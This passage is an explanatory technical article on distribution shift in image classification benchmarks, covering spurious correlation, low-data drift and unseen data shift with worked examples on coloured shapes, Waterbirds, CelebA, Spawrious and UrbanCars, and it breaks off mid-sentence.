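# Spurious correlation, low-data drift and unseen data shift in image benchmarks, and what each one tests

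## Labels, attributes and how a shift is built from them

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns one answer from a fixed list. For example, it might identify the animal in a photograph or detect whether a slide of tissue contains a tumour. Engineers gather a *training set* of images, each paired with the right answer (its *label*), and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels. The engineers then run the classifier on a *test set*, which contains labelled images not used in training, and count how often it is right.

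In the simplest case, the training and test images are drawn at random from the same collection, so whatever is common in one set is common in the other. This is seldom true for classifiers in actual use. A *distribution* is, roughly, how often each sort of image turns up, and a *distribution shift* is a difference between the training and test distributions. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets with such shifts from practical applications. In one, a tumour classifier learns from slides from a few hospitals and then has to work at others. In another, an animal classifier moves from one set of camera traps (automatic cameras left in the field) to new ones. On all ten datasets, Koh and colleagues found that models with standard training did substantially worse on the shifted data.

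A classifier may score lower because it relied on something that went along with the label in training and no longer does, because it had very few training images of some condition, or because it had none. In *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) named these three situations *spurious correlation*, *low-data drift* and *unseen data shift*, and described how to produce each one from the same labelled images. They worked at the AI company DeepMind and presented the paper at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2022.

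Wiles and colleagues wanted separate tests because earlier benchmarks (datasets with an agreed way of scoring) mostly came with the shift already built in. WILDS, for example, has fixed training and test splits, which Koh and colleagues chose with experts in each application to make them realistic. But this means an experimenter cannot keep the same tumour images and strengthen the correlation, or double the number of slides from the rare hospital. Wiles and colleagues compared their framework with the three closest benchmark studies, including WILDS, and judged that none let the experimenter control the shift. Artificial datasets did isolate particular shifts, which Koh and colleagues valued, but comparing kinds of shift across different datasets also changes the images, the task and the difficulty.

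### One image-making process, different frequencies

The framework describes an image by a list of properties, each with a finite number of possible values. One property is the label, and the others are *attributes*, which should not determine the prediction. In a mammogram, the label might be cancer or benign, and the hospital that took the image would be an attribute. A *cell* is one combination of a label value and an attribute value, such as cancer images from one particular hospital. Many papers call a cell a group.

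Wiles and colleagues then split the distribution of labelled images into two factors:

p(attributes, image) = p(attributes) × p(image | attributes)

In this formula, "attributes" includes the label. The first factor is how often each combination of attributes occurs. The second is how likely each image is, given a combination. For example, p(image | red, square) covers images of red squares of any size, at any position and angle.

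The equation is a rule of probability, so it holds for any collection of images. Wiles and colleagues then assume that the second factor is the same in the training data, the test data and the world at large, so that only the first factor can change. They motivate this assumption by supposing that hidden factors, written *z*, give rise to both the recorded properties and the pixels. Someone who collects mostly blue ellipses and red hearts changes how often each combination appears, and therefore which hidden factors are common in the collection, but the blue ellipses in it look the same as blue ellipses anywhere else.

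The University of Pennsylvania's *distribution shift* lecture notes use a simpler version of the same idea. They write p(x, y) = p(y)p(x | y) for an image x and its label y, and define *label shift* as a change in p(y). Wiles and colleagues in effect replace the single label with a list of properties, so they can change the mix of hospitals as well as the share of tumours.

The assumption excludes some shifts. One is *concept shift*, which Dive into Deep Learning's textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes as a change in the definition of a label itself. If pathologists redrew the line between benign and malignant, the cell "malignant, second hospital" would contain different images from before, and no adjustment of frequencies could describe that. The assumption also fails when a hospital replaces its scanner and nobody has recorded which scanner took which image, because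 the process that was supposed to be fixed has changed. Adding the scanner to the list of attributes makes this a change of frequencies again. Wiles and colleagues allow the list to be extremely long, which makes the assumption easier to accept, although their experiments use two properties at a time (the label and one attribute).

### A grid of three shapes and three colours

Wiles and colleagues use dSprites as their running example. It is a set of simple computer-drawn hearts, ellipses and squares that vary in position, size and angle, to which they added the colours red, green and blue. Shape is the label and colour is the attribute, so there are nine cells, one for each combination of shape and colour. Suppose each cell has 1,000 images available for training (a round number to keep the arithmetic easy).

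The test set contains equal numbers from all nine cells, say 100 of each, and none of its images appear in training. Each colour is split equally among squares, ellipses and hearts, so colour gives no information about shape at test time. Wiles and colleagues chose this even mix because it represents every value and makes the properties independent, and they assume it for all three shifts. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) kept the even mix when they reused the framework in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*. Their version of dSprites has four properties with three values each, which gives 81 equally common combinations.

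The shifts differ only in how many training images come from each cell of the grid of labels and attributes. For a spurious correlation, the experimenter takes every image from three cells along the diagonal and adds N images drawn evenly from the whole grid.

**Spurious correlation: training images per cell**

| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 1,000 + N/9 | N/9 | N/9 |
| Ellipse | N/9 | 1,000 + N/9 | N/9 |
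| Heart | N/9 | N/9 | 1,000 + N/9 |

Nearly every red training image is a square, nearly every green one is an ellipse and nearly every blue one is a heart. A third of the N draws fall on the diagonal, which contains these three pairings, and in this example they can only repeat images already in the training set. The other two thirds are the *counterexamples*, training images that don't follow these pairings.

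In low-data drift, shape and colour are unrelated and one colour is rare. The experimenter keeps all the red and green images and adds N blue ones.

**Low-data drift: training images per cell**

| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 1,000 | 1,000 | N/3 |
| Ellipse | 1,000 | 1,000 | N/3 |
| Heart | 1,000 | 1,000 | N/3 |

The entry N/3 is the average for an even draw. With only a few images, the split will be less even, and some shapes may have no blue examples.

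For unseen data shift the blue images disappear altogether.

**Unseen data shift: training images per cell**

| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Ellipse | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Heart | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

Wiles and colleagues describe this last set as the low-data recipe with N = 0. They also require at least two values of the attribute to remain in training, here red and green, so that the classifier has some chance to learn that colour can vary while the shape stays the same.

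The frequency of a cell is the frequency of its colour times the frequency of its shape among images of that colour, or p(colour) × p(shape | colour). In the spurious-correlation table, every column adds up to 1,000 + N/3, so the colours are as evenly represented as in the test set and only p(shape | colour) has changed. In the other two tables, the shapes are evenly mixed within each colour that is present, and only p(colour) has changed. Wiles and colleagues regard the three shifts as building blocks because any shift involving one label and one attribute is some combination of changes to these two terms.

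### What N controls

N sets how severe the shift is. When N is small, the classifier has few images from the scarce part of the distribution, and raising N brings the training set closer to the test mix. However, the same N does not give the same number of scarce images in both recipes. With N = 90, the low-data set has 90 blue images, about 30 for each shape, while the spurious-correlation set has 60 counterexamples, ten in each of six cells. The low-data set is also larger overall, with 6,090 images against 3,090, so a gap in accuracy between the two could partly reflect the difference in training set size. To look at size separately, Wiles and colleagues also ran low-data experiments in which they shrank the whole training set and kept the proportion of scarce images constant.

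For spurious correlation, Wiles and colleagues require N, the number of training images drawn from the full grid of shapes and colours, to be at least 1. If the training set held only red squares, green ellipses and blue hearts, "name the shape" and "name the colour" would both fit every image, and nothing in the data could show which rule the experimenter intended. Even one extra image may not settle it, since a single draw from the full grid has a one-in-three chance of landing on the diagonal, which holds those same three combinations. Jeon and colleagues illustrate spurious correlation with the diagonal cells alone, the case that Wiles and colleagues exclude. A low score means something different in each version. If the training set includes counterexamples, the classifier has failed to use the available evidence, but if it has none, the classifier has learned one of two rules that the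 training labels support equally.

When N is this small, it also matters which images are sampled, and Wiles and colleagues drew a new sample for each of five training runs.

The experimenters applied the recipes to six datasets, but the recipes fit less well outside the drawn shapes. Camelyon17 consists of tissue images from five hospitals. The label is whether a tumour is present, and the attribute is the hospital. For the spurious correlation, each hospital contributes only tumour images or only tumour-free ones. iWildCam contains camera-trap photographs, with the animal as the label and the camera's location as the attribute. Not every animal appears at every location, so the experimenters could not use a full grid and instead paired each animal with the location where it appears most often. For unseen data shift on these two datasets, they used the existing WILDS split instead of making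 their own. On SmallNORB, a set of photographs of toys, they used lighting as the attribute for spurious correlation and camera angle for the other two shifts, so differences between spurious correlation and the other shifts may partly reflect the change of attribute.

### Average accuracy and the worst cell

The ordinary way to train a classifier is *empirical risk minimisation*, or ERM. It looks for the classifier f with the smallest average error on the n training images,

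(1/n) × Σ loss(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)),

where xᵢ is an image, yᵢ its label, and the loss is a number that grows as the answer gets worse. Every image counts equally, which means that a cell counts in proportion to its size. In the low-data set with N = 90, blue images make up about 1.5% of the total, and mistakes on them barely affect the average.

*Average accuracy* is the share of test images that the classifier gets right. *Worst-group accuracy* is its accuracy in the cell where it does worst. Suppose a classifier names every red and green shape correctly but gets only half of the blue images of each shape right. Its average accuracy is 99.3% on new images in the same proportions as that low-data training set and 83.3% on the even test set, where its worst-group accuracy is 50%.

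Gaps like this occur with real models. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Waterbirds dataset, which places photographs of birds on backgrounds of land or water, with most waterbirds on water and most landbirds on land. Of its 4,795 training images, only 56 show a waterbird on land. An ERM model that fitted the training images perfectly had an average test accuracy of 97.3% when groups were weighted by their training proportions, but its accuracy on the worst group was 60.0%.

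Papers compute "average" accuracy in different ways, and the difference is large enough to mislead. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) weights each group's accuracy by the group's size in the training data, which keeps the average close to the accuracy on the most common groups. In *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023), an ERM model on Waterbirds scores 98.1% when the four groups are weighted by their training proportions, 88.1% when they count equally, and 70.7% in the worst group. Worst-group accuracy needs no weights and remains a standard measure, and *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) uses it as the primary one. However, someone must define the groups beforehand, and the measure understates a failure confined to part of a group.

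The standard model that Wiles and colleagues use as a baseline in the original experiments draws images from scarce cells more often during training to even out the mix, so it is not plain ERM. In the low-data set with N = 90, evening out the colours means drawing each blue image about 33 times as often as each red one. This correction is impossible when there are no blue images. They report overall accuracy, not worst-group accuracy. On an evenly mixed test set, overall accuracy gives every cell the same weight, but a classifier that gets every image in one cell of the grid wrong and all the others right still scores 88.9%.

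## Spurious correlation: an attribute that predicts the label only in training

If N = 30 in the spurious-correlation table above, the training set has 3,000 images of red squares, green ellipses and blue hearts, plus 30 images drawn evenly from the whole grid. About ten of those 30 fall on the diagonal, so roughly 20 of the 3,030 training images are counterexamples. A classifier that ignores shape and predicts "square" for red, "ellipse" for green and "heart" for blue gets about 3,010 training images right, or 99.3%. In the test set, only a third of the images of each colour have the shape it predicts, so its accuracy is 33.3%, and it gets every image wrong in six of the nine cells.

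A classifier that names the shape correctly scores 100% on both sets, so it beats the colour classifier by less than one percentage point in training and by almost 67 points at test. Engineers who checked the colour classifier on held-out images from the training collection would see about 99.3% again and would probably accept it.

### The formal definition

Wiles and colleagues say that a spurious correlation arises when two properties are correlated in training and independent at test. The training half of the condition is

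p_train(yᵃ | yᵇ and all other properties) > p_train(yᵃ | all other properties),

where yᵃ and yᵇ are values of the two properties. In words, yᵇ makes yᵃ more likely even for someone who already knows everything else on the list. In the example the list contains only shape and colour. The share of squares among red training images is (1,000 + N/9) / (1,000 + N/3), which is 99.3% for N = 30, while squares make up a third of the training set as a whole. At test both shares are a third.

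The inequality does not distinguish the label from the attribute. As Wiles and colleagues point out, a model that learns to predict colour more easily than shape will generalise well if colour is the label and poorly if shape is.

In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) define spurious correlation without a list of attributes. They divide the image into a core part, whose relation to the label stays the same, and a spurious part, whose relation to the label changes between training and test. Under their definition p(image | label) changes, whereas Wiles and colleagues hold p(image | attributes) fixed and change only how often each combination of attributes occurs. Both definitions fit the coloured shapes. Pictures of squares differ between training and test, because nearly all the training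 squares are red and most of the test squares are not, but pictures of red squares look the same in both.

Ordinary photograph collections contain many such pairings. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) notes that in ImageNet, a large and widely used set of labelled photographs, most butterfly pictures also show flowers and most tench pictures show someone holding the fish. A classifier that uses such context isn't necessarily broken, since people use context too. *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) says the harm begins when the background alone is enough to make the classifier predict an object that isn't in the picture.

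Wiles and colleagues require N to be at least 1 because at N = 0 the training labels fit "name the shape" and "name the colour" equally well. The same ambiguity can remain at a small N if all N draws land on the diagonal, which has probability (1/3)^N. This is 3.7% for three draws and below 0.002% for ten.

### Why training so often ends in the shortcut

Twenty counterexamples are enough to show that "name the colour" is the wrong rule, but a network may still settle on it because training adjusts the network's internal numbers in small steps, each meant to lower the average loss. A common loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. At the start the network is guessing, so p is about 1/3 and the average loss is about ln 3, or 1.10.

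Suppose the network then learns only colour, and gives each shape a probability equal to its frequency among training images of that colour. With N = 30, the average loss falls to 0.044, so colour alone has removed 96% of the loss. Learning shape would have removed all of it, which makes shape the better rule even by the training loss, but learning it now would reduce the average loss by only the remaining 0.044.

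About 85% of the remaining training loss of 0.044 comes from the 20 counterexamples. The network could remove it by learning to recognise shapes, or by memorising details of those 20 images, such as that the one small red figure in the upper left corner is a heart. Both methods bring the training loss to zero, but only learning shapes helps the network classify a new red heart.

This account depends on the network learning the shortcut first, and there is direct evidence that it often does. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, by Li, Evtimov and colleagues, tracked a network during standard training on UrbanCars, a set of composite pictures in which the label is a car's body type and both the background and a nearby object are misleading cues. The paper measured how often the network's answers matched each of these three properties on validation images where the three were unrelated, so chance was 50%.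 After one pass through the training data (an *epoch*), the answers matched the background 82.6% of the time and the nearby object 60.6% of the time. After the second epoch, the network had partly switched from the background to the object, with the background match rate down to 71.2% and the object match rate above 70%.

Sagawa and colleagues measured accuracy throughout training on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds. After one epoch, their ERM model had an average test accuracy of 93.8%, but it classified only 7.1% of the *training* images in its worst group correctly. By the end of training it classified all of them correctly, but its test accuracy on the worst group was still only the 60.0% mentioned earlier. We would expect this if the network learns the background first and then memorises many of the exceptions. When Sagawa and colleagues added a strong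 penalty on large weights, which kept the network from fitting every training image, the ERM model misclassified most of the rare group even in training, with a worst-group accuracy of 35.7% in training and 21.3% at test.

There is a weakness in the explanation, which is that "easy" can simply mean "learned first". Barsbey and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no canonical definition of easy and difficult features. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, avoid the circle by working with a mathematical model in which ease has its own measure. Each binary property of an image appears as a cloud of points around one of two centres, and its *separability* m is larger when the centres are far apart compared with the spread of the clouds. A linear classifier adds up the evidence from the two properties, giving the attribute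 a weight τ relative to the property that defines the label. Wang and colleagues take over a formula from earlier work for its accuracy, which one can write as

accuracy = Φ((m₁ ± τm₂) / √(m₁ + τ²m₂)),

where m₁ belongs to the property that defines the label, m₂ belongs to the attribute, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The plus sign applies to images that follow the correlation and the minus sign to counterexamples.

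If the correlation in training is perfect, the most accurate linear classifier has τ = 1. When the attribute is the easier property to separate, with m₁ = 1 and m₂ = 4, this classifier is right on 98.7% of the images that follow the correlation and 9.0% of those that break it. Swapping the two values leaves the first figure at 98.7% and raises the second to 91.0%. Training accuracy is the same in both cases, so whether the classifier stays accurate after the shift depends only on the relative ease of separating the two properties. This also suggests what happens at N = 0, where the training labels can't determine which property the classifier should use.

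A second reason for using a shortcut is that the attribute can improve accuracy in training. In the model with m₁ = 1, the defining property alone would give an accuracy of only 84.1%, and adding the attribute raises it. This can't explain the coloured shapes, where shape alone is enough for 100%, but it may well matter for blurred photographs or ambiguous tissue slides. The model describes the best possible linear classifier, so it doesn't cover the order in which a deep network learns.

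Training settings also affect how strongly a network relies on the shortcut. Barsbey and colleagues varied the learning rate, which is the size of each training step, and found that large rates made models less reliant on spurious features across artificial data, altered versions of standard image sets, and the photographic datasets CelebA and Waterbirds. They connect the effect with confident mistakes on counterexamples. The loss formula suggests why these mistakes could matter. A counterexample whose correct answer gets a probability of 0.0001 adds 9.2 to the total loss, while a typical red square in the calculation above adds less than 0.01, so twenty counterexamples can add substantially to the total if the network is confident enough in its wrong answers.

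### The right feature is often learned but not used

A classifier that relies on the background to identify birds may still have learned a lot about birds. In a typical image network, many layers turn the picture into a list of numbers, called *features*, and a last layer computes a weighted sum of the features for each possible answer. The features could contain good information about the bird even if the last layer gives most of the weight to those that describe the background.

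Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds with ResNet-50, a 50-layer network pretrained on ImageNet. They made versions of the training set in which the background matched the bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of the images, and one in which every bird stood on plain grey. They tested each model on birds against ordinary backgrounds and on birds against grey backgrounds.

**Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, from Kirichenko and colleagues**

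| Training images | Test with ordinary backgrounds | Test with grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches the bird in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches the bird in 100% | 38.4% | 94% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The second column of results hardly changes. With the background removed, even the model trained without any pictures of waterbirds on land recognised the birds about as well as the others. Its 38.4% on ordinary pictures therefore can't come from an inability to tell waterbirds from landbirds.

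If the information is present and the last layer uses it badly, replacing the last layer should help. Kirichenko and colleagues do this with *deep feature reweighting* (DFR). They train the whole network by ERM on the ordinary, skewed training set, then discard the last layer and freeze the rest. They fit a new last layer by logistic regression on a small set of held-out validation images with equal numbers from each group. This set includes every image from the smallest group and a random subset of each other group. They repeat the fit ten times with different random subsets and average the weights.

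This raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, where hair colour is the label and gender is the attribute. Average accuracy, weighted by the training proportions, fell from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 95.3% to 91.3% on CelebA. Such a fall is expected when a classifier stops using a cue that works for most of the images in the average.

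The network may have learned about birds from ImageNet rather than Waterbirds, so Kirichenko and colleagues also ran experiments without pretraining, on pictures made of two halves. The top half is the attribute, a handwritten 0 or 1 that is easy to recognize. The bottom half defines the label and is harder to recognize. Depending on the version, it shows a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. When the top half matched the label in every training image, the networks had 0% accuracy in the worst group. Yet for the digits and the clothes, a new last layer fitted on balanced data reached high accuracy with the same frozen features. For the cars and trucks it did not, unless the top half contradicted the label in at least 1% of the training images. The features can evidently lack information about what defines the label if the attribute predicts the label perfectly in training and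 is much simpler.

Unlike ordinary training, DFR also needs a group label for each retraining image and enough images from the rarest group. *Towards last-layer retraining for group robustness with fewer annotations* (LaBonte and colleagues, 2023) later reduced the number of group labels needed, and *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) aimed to do without them. Kirichenko and colleagues got clearly worse results when they reused training images for the retraining. One likely reason is that a network that has already memorised its counterexamples produces features that make them look easy to classify.

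DFR has not always been sufficient, despite the title of Kirichenko and colleagues' paper. On UrbanCars, Li and colleagues gave DFR the labels for both misleading cues, and it scored 89.7% on the training mix but 44.5% on pictures in which both cues suggested the wrong label. DI, which trained the entire network with the same labels, scored 89.0% and 89.4% respectively. This suggests that DFR's frozen features lacked something that full training could supply. However, Li and colleagues list DFR as using cue labels for the training images as well as the validation images. If the retraining used the training images, some of the shortfall would come from the problem that Kirichenko and colleagues had already described.

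Their own texture experiment suggests a similar limit. On pictures whose outline suggests one object and whose surface suggests another, an ImageNet network classified by outline 21.4% of the time. Retraining only the last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%. A new last layer can make better use of the features a network has already learned, which is nearly enough on Waterbirds, but it can't add features the network hasn't learned.

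### Choosing which cells to fill

The simplest way to build a spurious correlation is to take a collection with labels for two properties and decide how many images of each combination to include. Colored MNIST does this with handwritten digits. The digit is the label, and the experimenter colours the grey images so that each digit usually appears in one colour. In the version that Barsbey and colleagues use, 2.5% of the training images break the pairing, which would be 1,500 images in the usual MNIST training set of 60,000. In the test set, colour and digit are independent.

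The experimenter applies the colour, so the digits are the same in every cell and the test is about as clean as this kind of test gets. But a uniform colour is a crude cue and has little in common with the backgrounds and incidental objects that mislead classifiers on photographs, as Lynch and colleagues complain. The experimenter also chooses the proportion of counterexamples. Barsbey and colleagues set it at 10% for two related datasets because those were already harder, so results from different datasets, or from different versions of the same one, don't reflect the same level of severity.

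The attribute is harder to change in photographs of people, such as the celebrity portraits in CelebA, which are labelled for many facial attributes. Sagawa and colleagues used hair colour (blond or dark) as the label and gender (male or female) as the attribute, and kept the existing training split of 162,770 images. Only 1,387 of these show blond men. According to Kirichenko and colleagues, dark-haired women make up 44% of the data, dark-haired men 41% and blond women 14%.

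About 24% of the women in the collection are blond, compared with about 2% of the men. Because most people of both genders have dark hair, the best rule that uses gender alone is to answer "dark" for everybody, which is right about 85% of the time. Gender helps only in combination with other evidence. A low score for blond men may therefore reflect the shortage of blond people, or of blond men in particular, as well as the correlation between hair color and gender.

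CelebA also doesn't show which visible cue the classifier uses, because gender correlates with make-up, hair length and much else. Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with "wearing lipstick" and added four other attributes as distractions. *Group DRO*, a training method that gives extra weight to whichever group currently has the highest loss, still reached 78.9% accuracy in the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% with the true gender labels and 37.8% for ERM. It worked tolerably well with the wrong attribute because lipstick and gender overlap so much. Experimenters also can't produce more portraits of blond men on demand, so they can only vary the correlation by discarding data.

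### Pasting objects onto backgrounds

Waterbirds gives the experimenter more control. Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of photographs that came with an exact outline of each bird, and placed them on scenes from a separate collection. The water backgrounds are oceans and lakes, and the land backgrounds are bamboo and broadleaf forests. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, are labelled waterbirds, and all other species are labelled landbirds. In training, 95% of the birds in each class appear on the matching background.

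The training set has 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. In the validation and test sets, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. Kirichenko and colleagues list the same four training counts but assign them to the wrong groups. Sagawa and colleagues, who built the dataset, identify waterbirds on land as the smallest group.

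Cutting and pasting separates the bird from its surroundings, but waterbirds remain much rarer than landbirds, so the dataset combines the correlation with a class imbalance. The edges and lighting of the pasted birds may also look wrong against the new scene. Unfamiliar backgrounds can lower accuracy too. Kirichenko and colleagues trained one model only on birds on grey, so it had no opportunity to associate water with waterbirds. Its worst-group accuracy still dropped from 95.5% to 75.2% when the test pictures had ordinary backgrounds, about the same as the score of the model trained on the standard 95% version. A score in the seventies on Waterbirds therefore doesn't prove that a model relies on a shortcut, because busy and unfamiliar backgrounds can produce it too. Comparing models that both saw ordinary backgrounds in training gives better evidence. The one trained with the correlation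 scored 73.8%, and the one trained without it scored 91.9%.

### Generating the images

For Spawrious, Lynch and colleagues generated pictures of four breeds of dog (bulldog, dachshund, labrador and corgi) on each of six backgrounds (beach, desert, dirt, jungle, mountain and snow). They used Stable Diffusion 1.4, which turns a written description into an image, and varied the dog's fur, its pose and the time of day in the descriptions. They then ran a second model to caption each picture and kept those whose captions contained the important keywords, such as "dog". They report 152,064 images in total, with 3,168 for each combination of breed and background.

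Half of the tests use *one-to-one* correlations, in which each breed has its own background. In one part of the easy version's training data, 97% of the bulldogs are in a desert, 97% of the dachshunds are in a jungle, and the other breeds follow the same pattern. The remaining 3% of every breed are on a beach. In a second part the split is 87% to 13%, so that training methods can use the difference to detect that the pairing isn't reliable. In the test data, every dog appears on a background that was paired with another breed in training.

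The other half use *many-to-many* correlations, which link a group of breeds to a group of backgrounds. In one version, bulldogs and dachshunds appear on beaches and in snow during training, while labradors and corgis appear on mountains and in deserts. At test time the two pairs swap backgrounds. Because each background appears with two breeds, a classifier has to learn something about dogs to tell a bulldog from a dachshund, but it can still use the background to narrow the breed to one of the two pairs.

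These designs differ from the grid of coloured shapes in ways that affect what a low score means. The one-to-one training sets contain no bulldog on another breed's usual background, and such misleading combinations appear only at test. Their counterexamples are pictures with the one background that all four breeds share, which is uninformative about breed. It is the beach in the easy and hard versions and the desert in the medium one. The many-to-many sets have no counterexamples with respect to the two pairs, so nothing in the training labels shows that a mountain is the wrong reason for ruling out a bulldog. Wiles and colleagues exclude this situation by requiring N to be at least 1. In the medium one-to-one version, the test corgis stand in snow, which is absent from the training data, so for a quarter of the classes the benchmark tests an unseen background rather than a reversed correlation.

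The image generator is also uncontrolled. It may draw corgis more accurately on a beach than in a jungle, or change the animal's size and posture to suit the setting. A caption containing the word "dog" doesn't confirm the breed. Lynch and colleagues chose the easy, medium and hard combinations by how well a standard ERM classifier did on them, so these levels describe difficulty for that kind of classifier. They say they have no theoretical explanation for the differences.

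### Planting two shortcuts at once

Each of these datasets has one recorded misleading attribute, and a classifier that stops using it appears to have solved the problem. UrbanCars has two, the background and an object beside the car, each of which is either urban or country. Li and colleagues made each picture by placing a cut-out car in the centre of the background and the object to its right. The label is the car's body type, with sedans and hatchbacks counted as urban and trucks and vans as country. A country scene might be a forest road with a cow beside the car, and an urban one might be an alley with a fire hydrant.

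The background and the object each match the car in 95% of the training images, independently of each other. Both match in 90.25% of the images, only the object in 4.75%, only the background in 4.75%, and neither in 0.25%. The test set contains all eight combinations of car, background and object equally often.

An ERM model scored 97.6% on the training mix. Its accuracy was 15.3 percentage points lower when only the background was misleading, 11.2 points lower when only the object was, and 69.2 points lower when both were. If the two effects were additive, the combined drop would be about 26 points. Apparently the model could use either cue to compensate for the other, and its accuracy collapsed only when both were misleading. A benchmark that records only the background would have shown a moderate weakness.

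Li and colleagues then tried to remove one shortcut at a time. With background labels, Group DRO cut the accuracy drop from misleading backgrounds from 15.4 points under ERM to 4.2, but increased the drop from misleading objects from 11.3 points to 26.9. With object labels, it increased the background drop to 31.4 points. Shrinking the training set to equalize the object groups increased the background drop to 60.2 points. This fits the account of training given earlier, since balancing the groups for one cue leaves the other cue right 95% of the time, and using that cue becomes the quickest remaining way to lower the training loss.

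Li and colleagues report the same trade-off on ImageNet, where it is much weaker. Many ImageNet pictures of cartons have a Chinese watermark across the middle, and adding a watermark to other pictures makes classifiers more likely to predict "carton". Training the last layer on pictures with altered textures reduced the reliance on texture but raised the effect of the watermark on carton accuracy from 30 to 36 points. Several of the other increases they count as amplified shortcuts are only 1% to 3% of the original gap, which is too small to support a conclusion. The evidence that shortcuts replace each other comes mainly from UrbanCars, where the effects are large but the two cues are independent by design. In real street scenes, cows and forest roads tend to appear together, so it is unclear how far the result applies there.

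### Whether the benchmarks agree and are still hard

One way to compare the datasets is by how well a classifier would do using only the planted attribute. The figures below follow from the proportions in each design.

| Dataset | Counterexamples in training | Attribute-only accuracy in training | Attribute-only accuracy at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured shapes, N = 30 | 0.7% | 99.3% | 33.3% |
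| Colored MNIST, 2.5% version | 2.5% | 97.5% | about 10% |
| Waterbirds | 5% | 95% | 50% |
| UrbanCars, background only | 5% | 95% | 50% |
| Spawrious, one-to-one easy, first part | 3% | 97.8% | 0% |
| Spawrious, many-to-many | none | 50% | 0% |

A model that relies only on the spurious attribute can score anywhere from 0% to 50% at test, depending on the number of classes and on whether the test set mixes the attribute evenly across classes or reverses the pairing. Raw scores from different benchmarks therefore can't be compared directly. For example, 50% on Waterbirds is a worse result than 50% on the hardest part of Spawrious.

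The benefit of a remedy also differs between benchmarks. In the comparison by Kirichenko and colleagues, group DRO reaches 91.4% accuracy in the worst group on Waterbirds, against 74.9% for ERM. On Spawrious, with a smaller ResNet-18, Lynch and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 63.5% for group DRO and 63.1% for ERM. This may be because Waterbirds has 56 training pictures of waterbirds on land, which group DRO can give more weight. Spawrious has no training pictures of its misleading combinations, so group DRO can't reweight them.

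Training settings can change the result considerably, even on a single benchmark. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments on Waterbirds, ERM's worst-group accuracy is 6.7% after one epoch and 60.0% at the end of training. Kirichenko and colleagues report 74.9% for the same type of network. The 2025 learning-rate study by Barsbey and colleagues is the most encouraging evidence that benchmarks agree, since one change in training helped on artificial, altered and photographic data. But the study concerns only the direction of one effect. It doesn't show that a model which resists one shortcut will resist another, and UrbanCars gives good reason to doubt that.

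Waterbirds has little room left for improvement. DFR's 92.9% is slightly above the 91.9% that Kirichenko and colleagues got by training on a version without the correlation, so the correlation probably doesn't cause most of the remaining errors. Lynch and colleagues argued in 2023 that both Waterbirds and CelebA were close to saturation, and cited a finding that simply balancing the classes removes most of their difficulty. Researchers still use both datasets. Barsbey and colleagues ran experiments on them in 2025, and Wang and colleagues introduced Waterbirds as the canonical example in 2026.

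Spawrious and UrbanCars were harder when they appeared. None of the methods that Lynch and colleagues tried got above 70% on the hardest part of Spawrious with a ResNet-50, although the missing counterexamples make it unclear what the best achievable score is. On UrbanCars, the difficulty depends on what the engineer knows beforehand. With labels for both cues, DI lost no accuracy when both were misleading. Li and colleagues' own method, *Last Layer Ensemble*, lost 5.9 points when they specified which two cues to vary but provided no labels for them. Among the methods they tested that try to discover the cues without either kind of information, the best lost 40.1 points.

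## Low-data drift: attribute values with few training images

A classifier can fail on blue hearts without having learned any misleading rule about blue. This can happen in low-data drift, which Wiles and colleagues define as

p_train(yᵃ = v) ≪ p_test(yᵃ = v),

where yᵃ is an attribute, such as colour, and v is one of its values, such as blue. With N = 90 in the low-data table, blue images make up about 1.5% of the training set and 33.3% of the test set.

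The shapes are evenly mixed within each colour, so a network that learned only colour would have to guess the shape, and its average loss would stay at ln 3, or 1.10. Learning colour removed 96% of that loss in the spurious-correlation example, but it doesn't reduce the loss here. The network has to learn shapes, which it does mostly from the 6,000 red and green images.

How well this carries over to blue depends on what the network has learned. If it finds outlines wherever a figure differs from its background, it can recognize a blue heart as easily as a red one. But a digital image stores its red, green and blue light separately, and a network trained almost entirely on red and green figures may hardly use the blue values. In that case it has to learn how blue shapes look from the 90 blue images alone, with about 30 images per shape to cover every size, position and angle.

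Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, describe a closely related shift, *attribute imbalance*, and say that it makes a classifier less confident about images with the rare attribute. They explain this with the ratio

p(a | y, x_core) / p(a | x_core),

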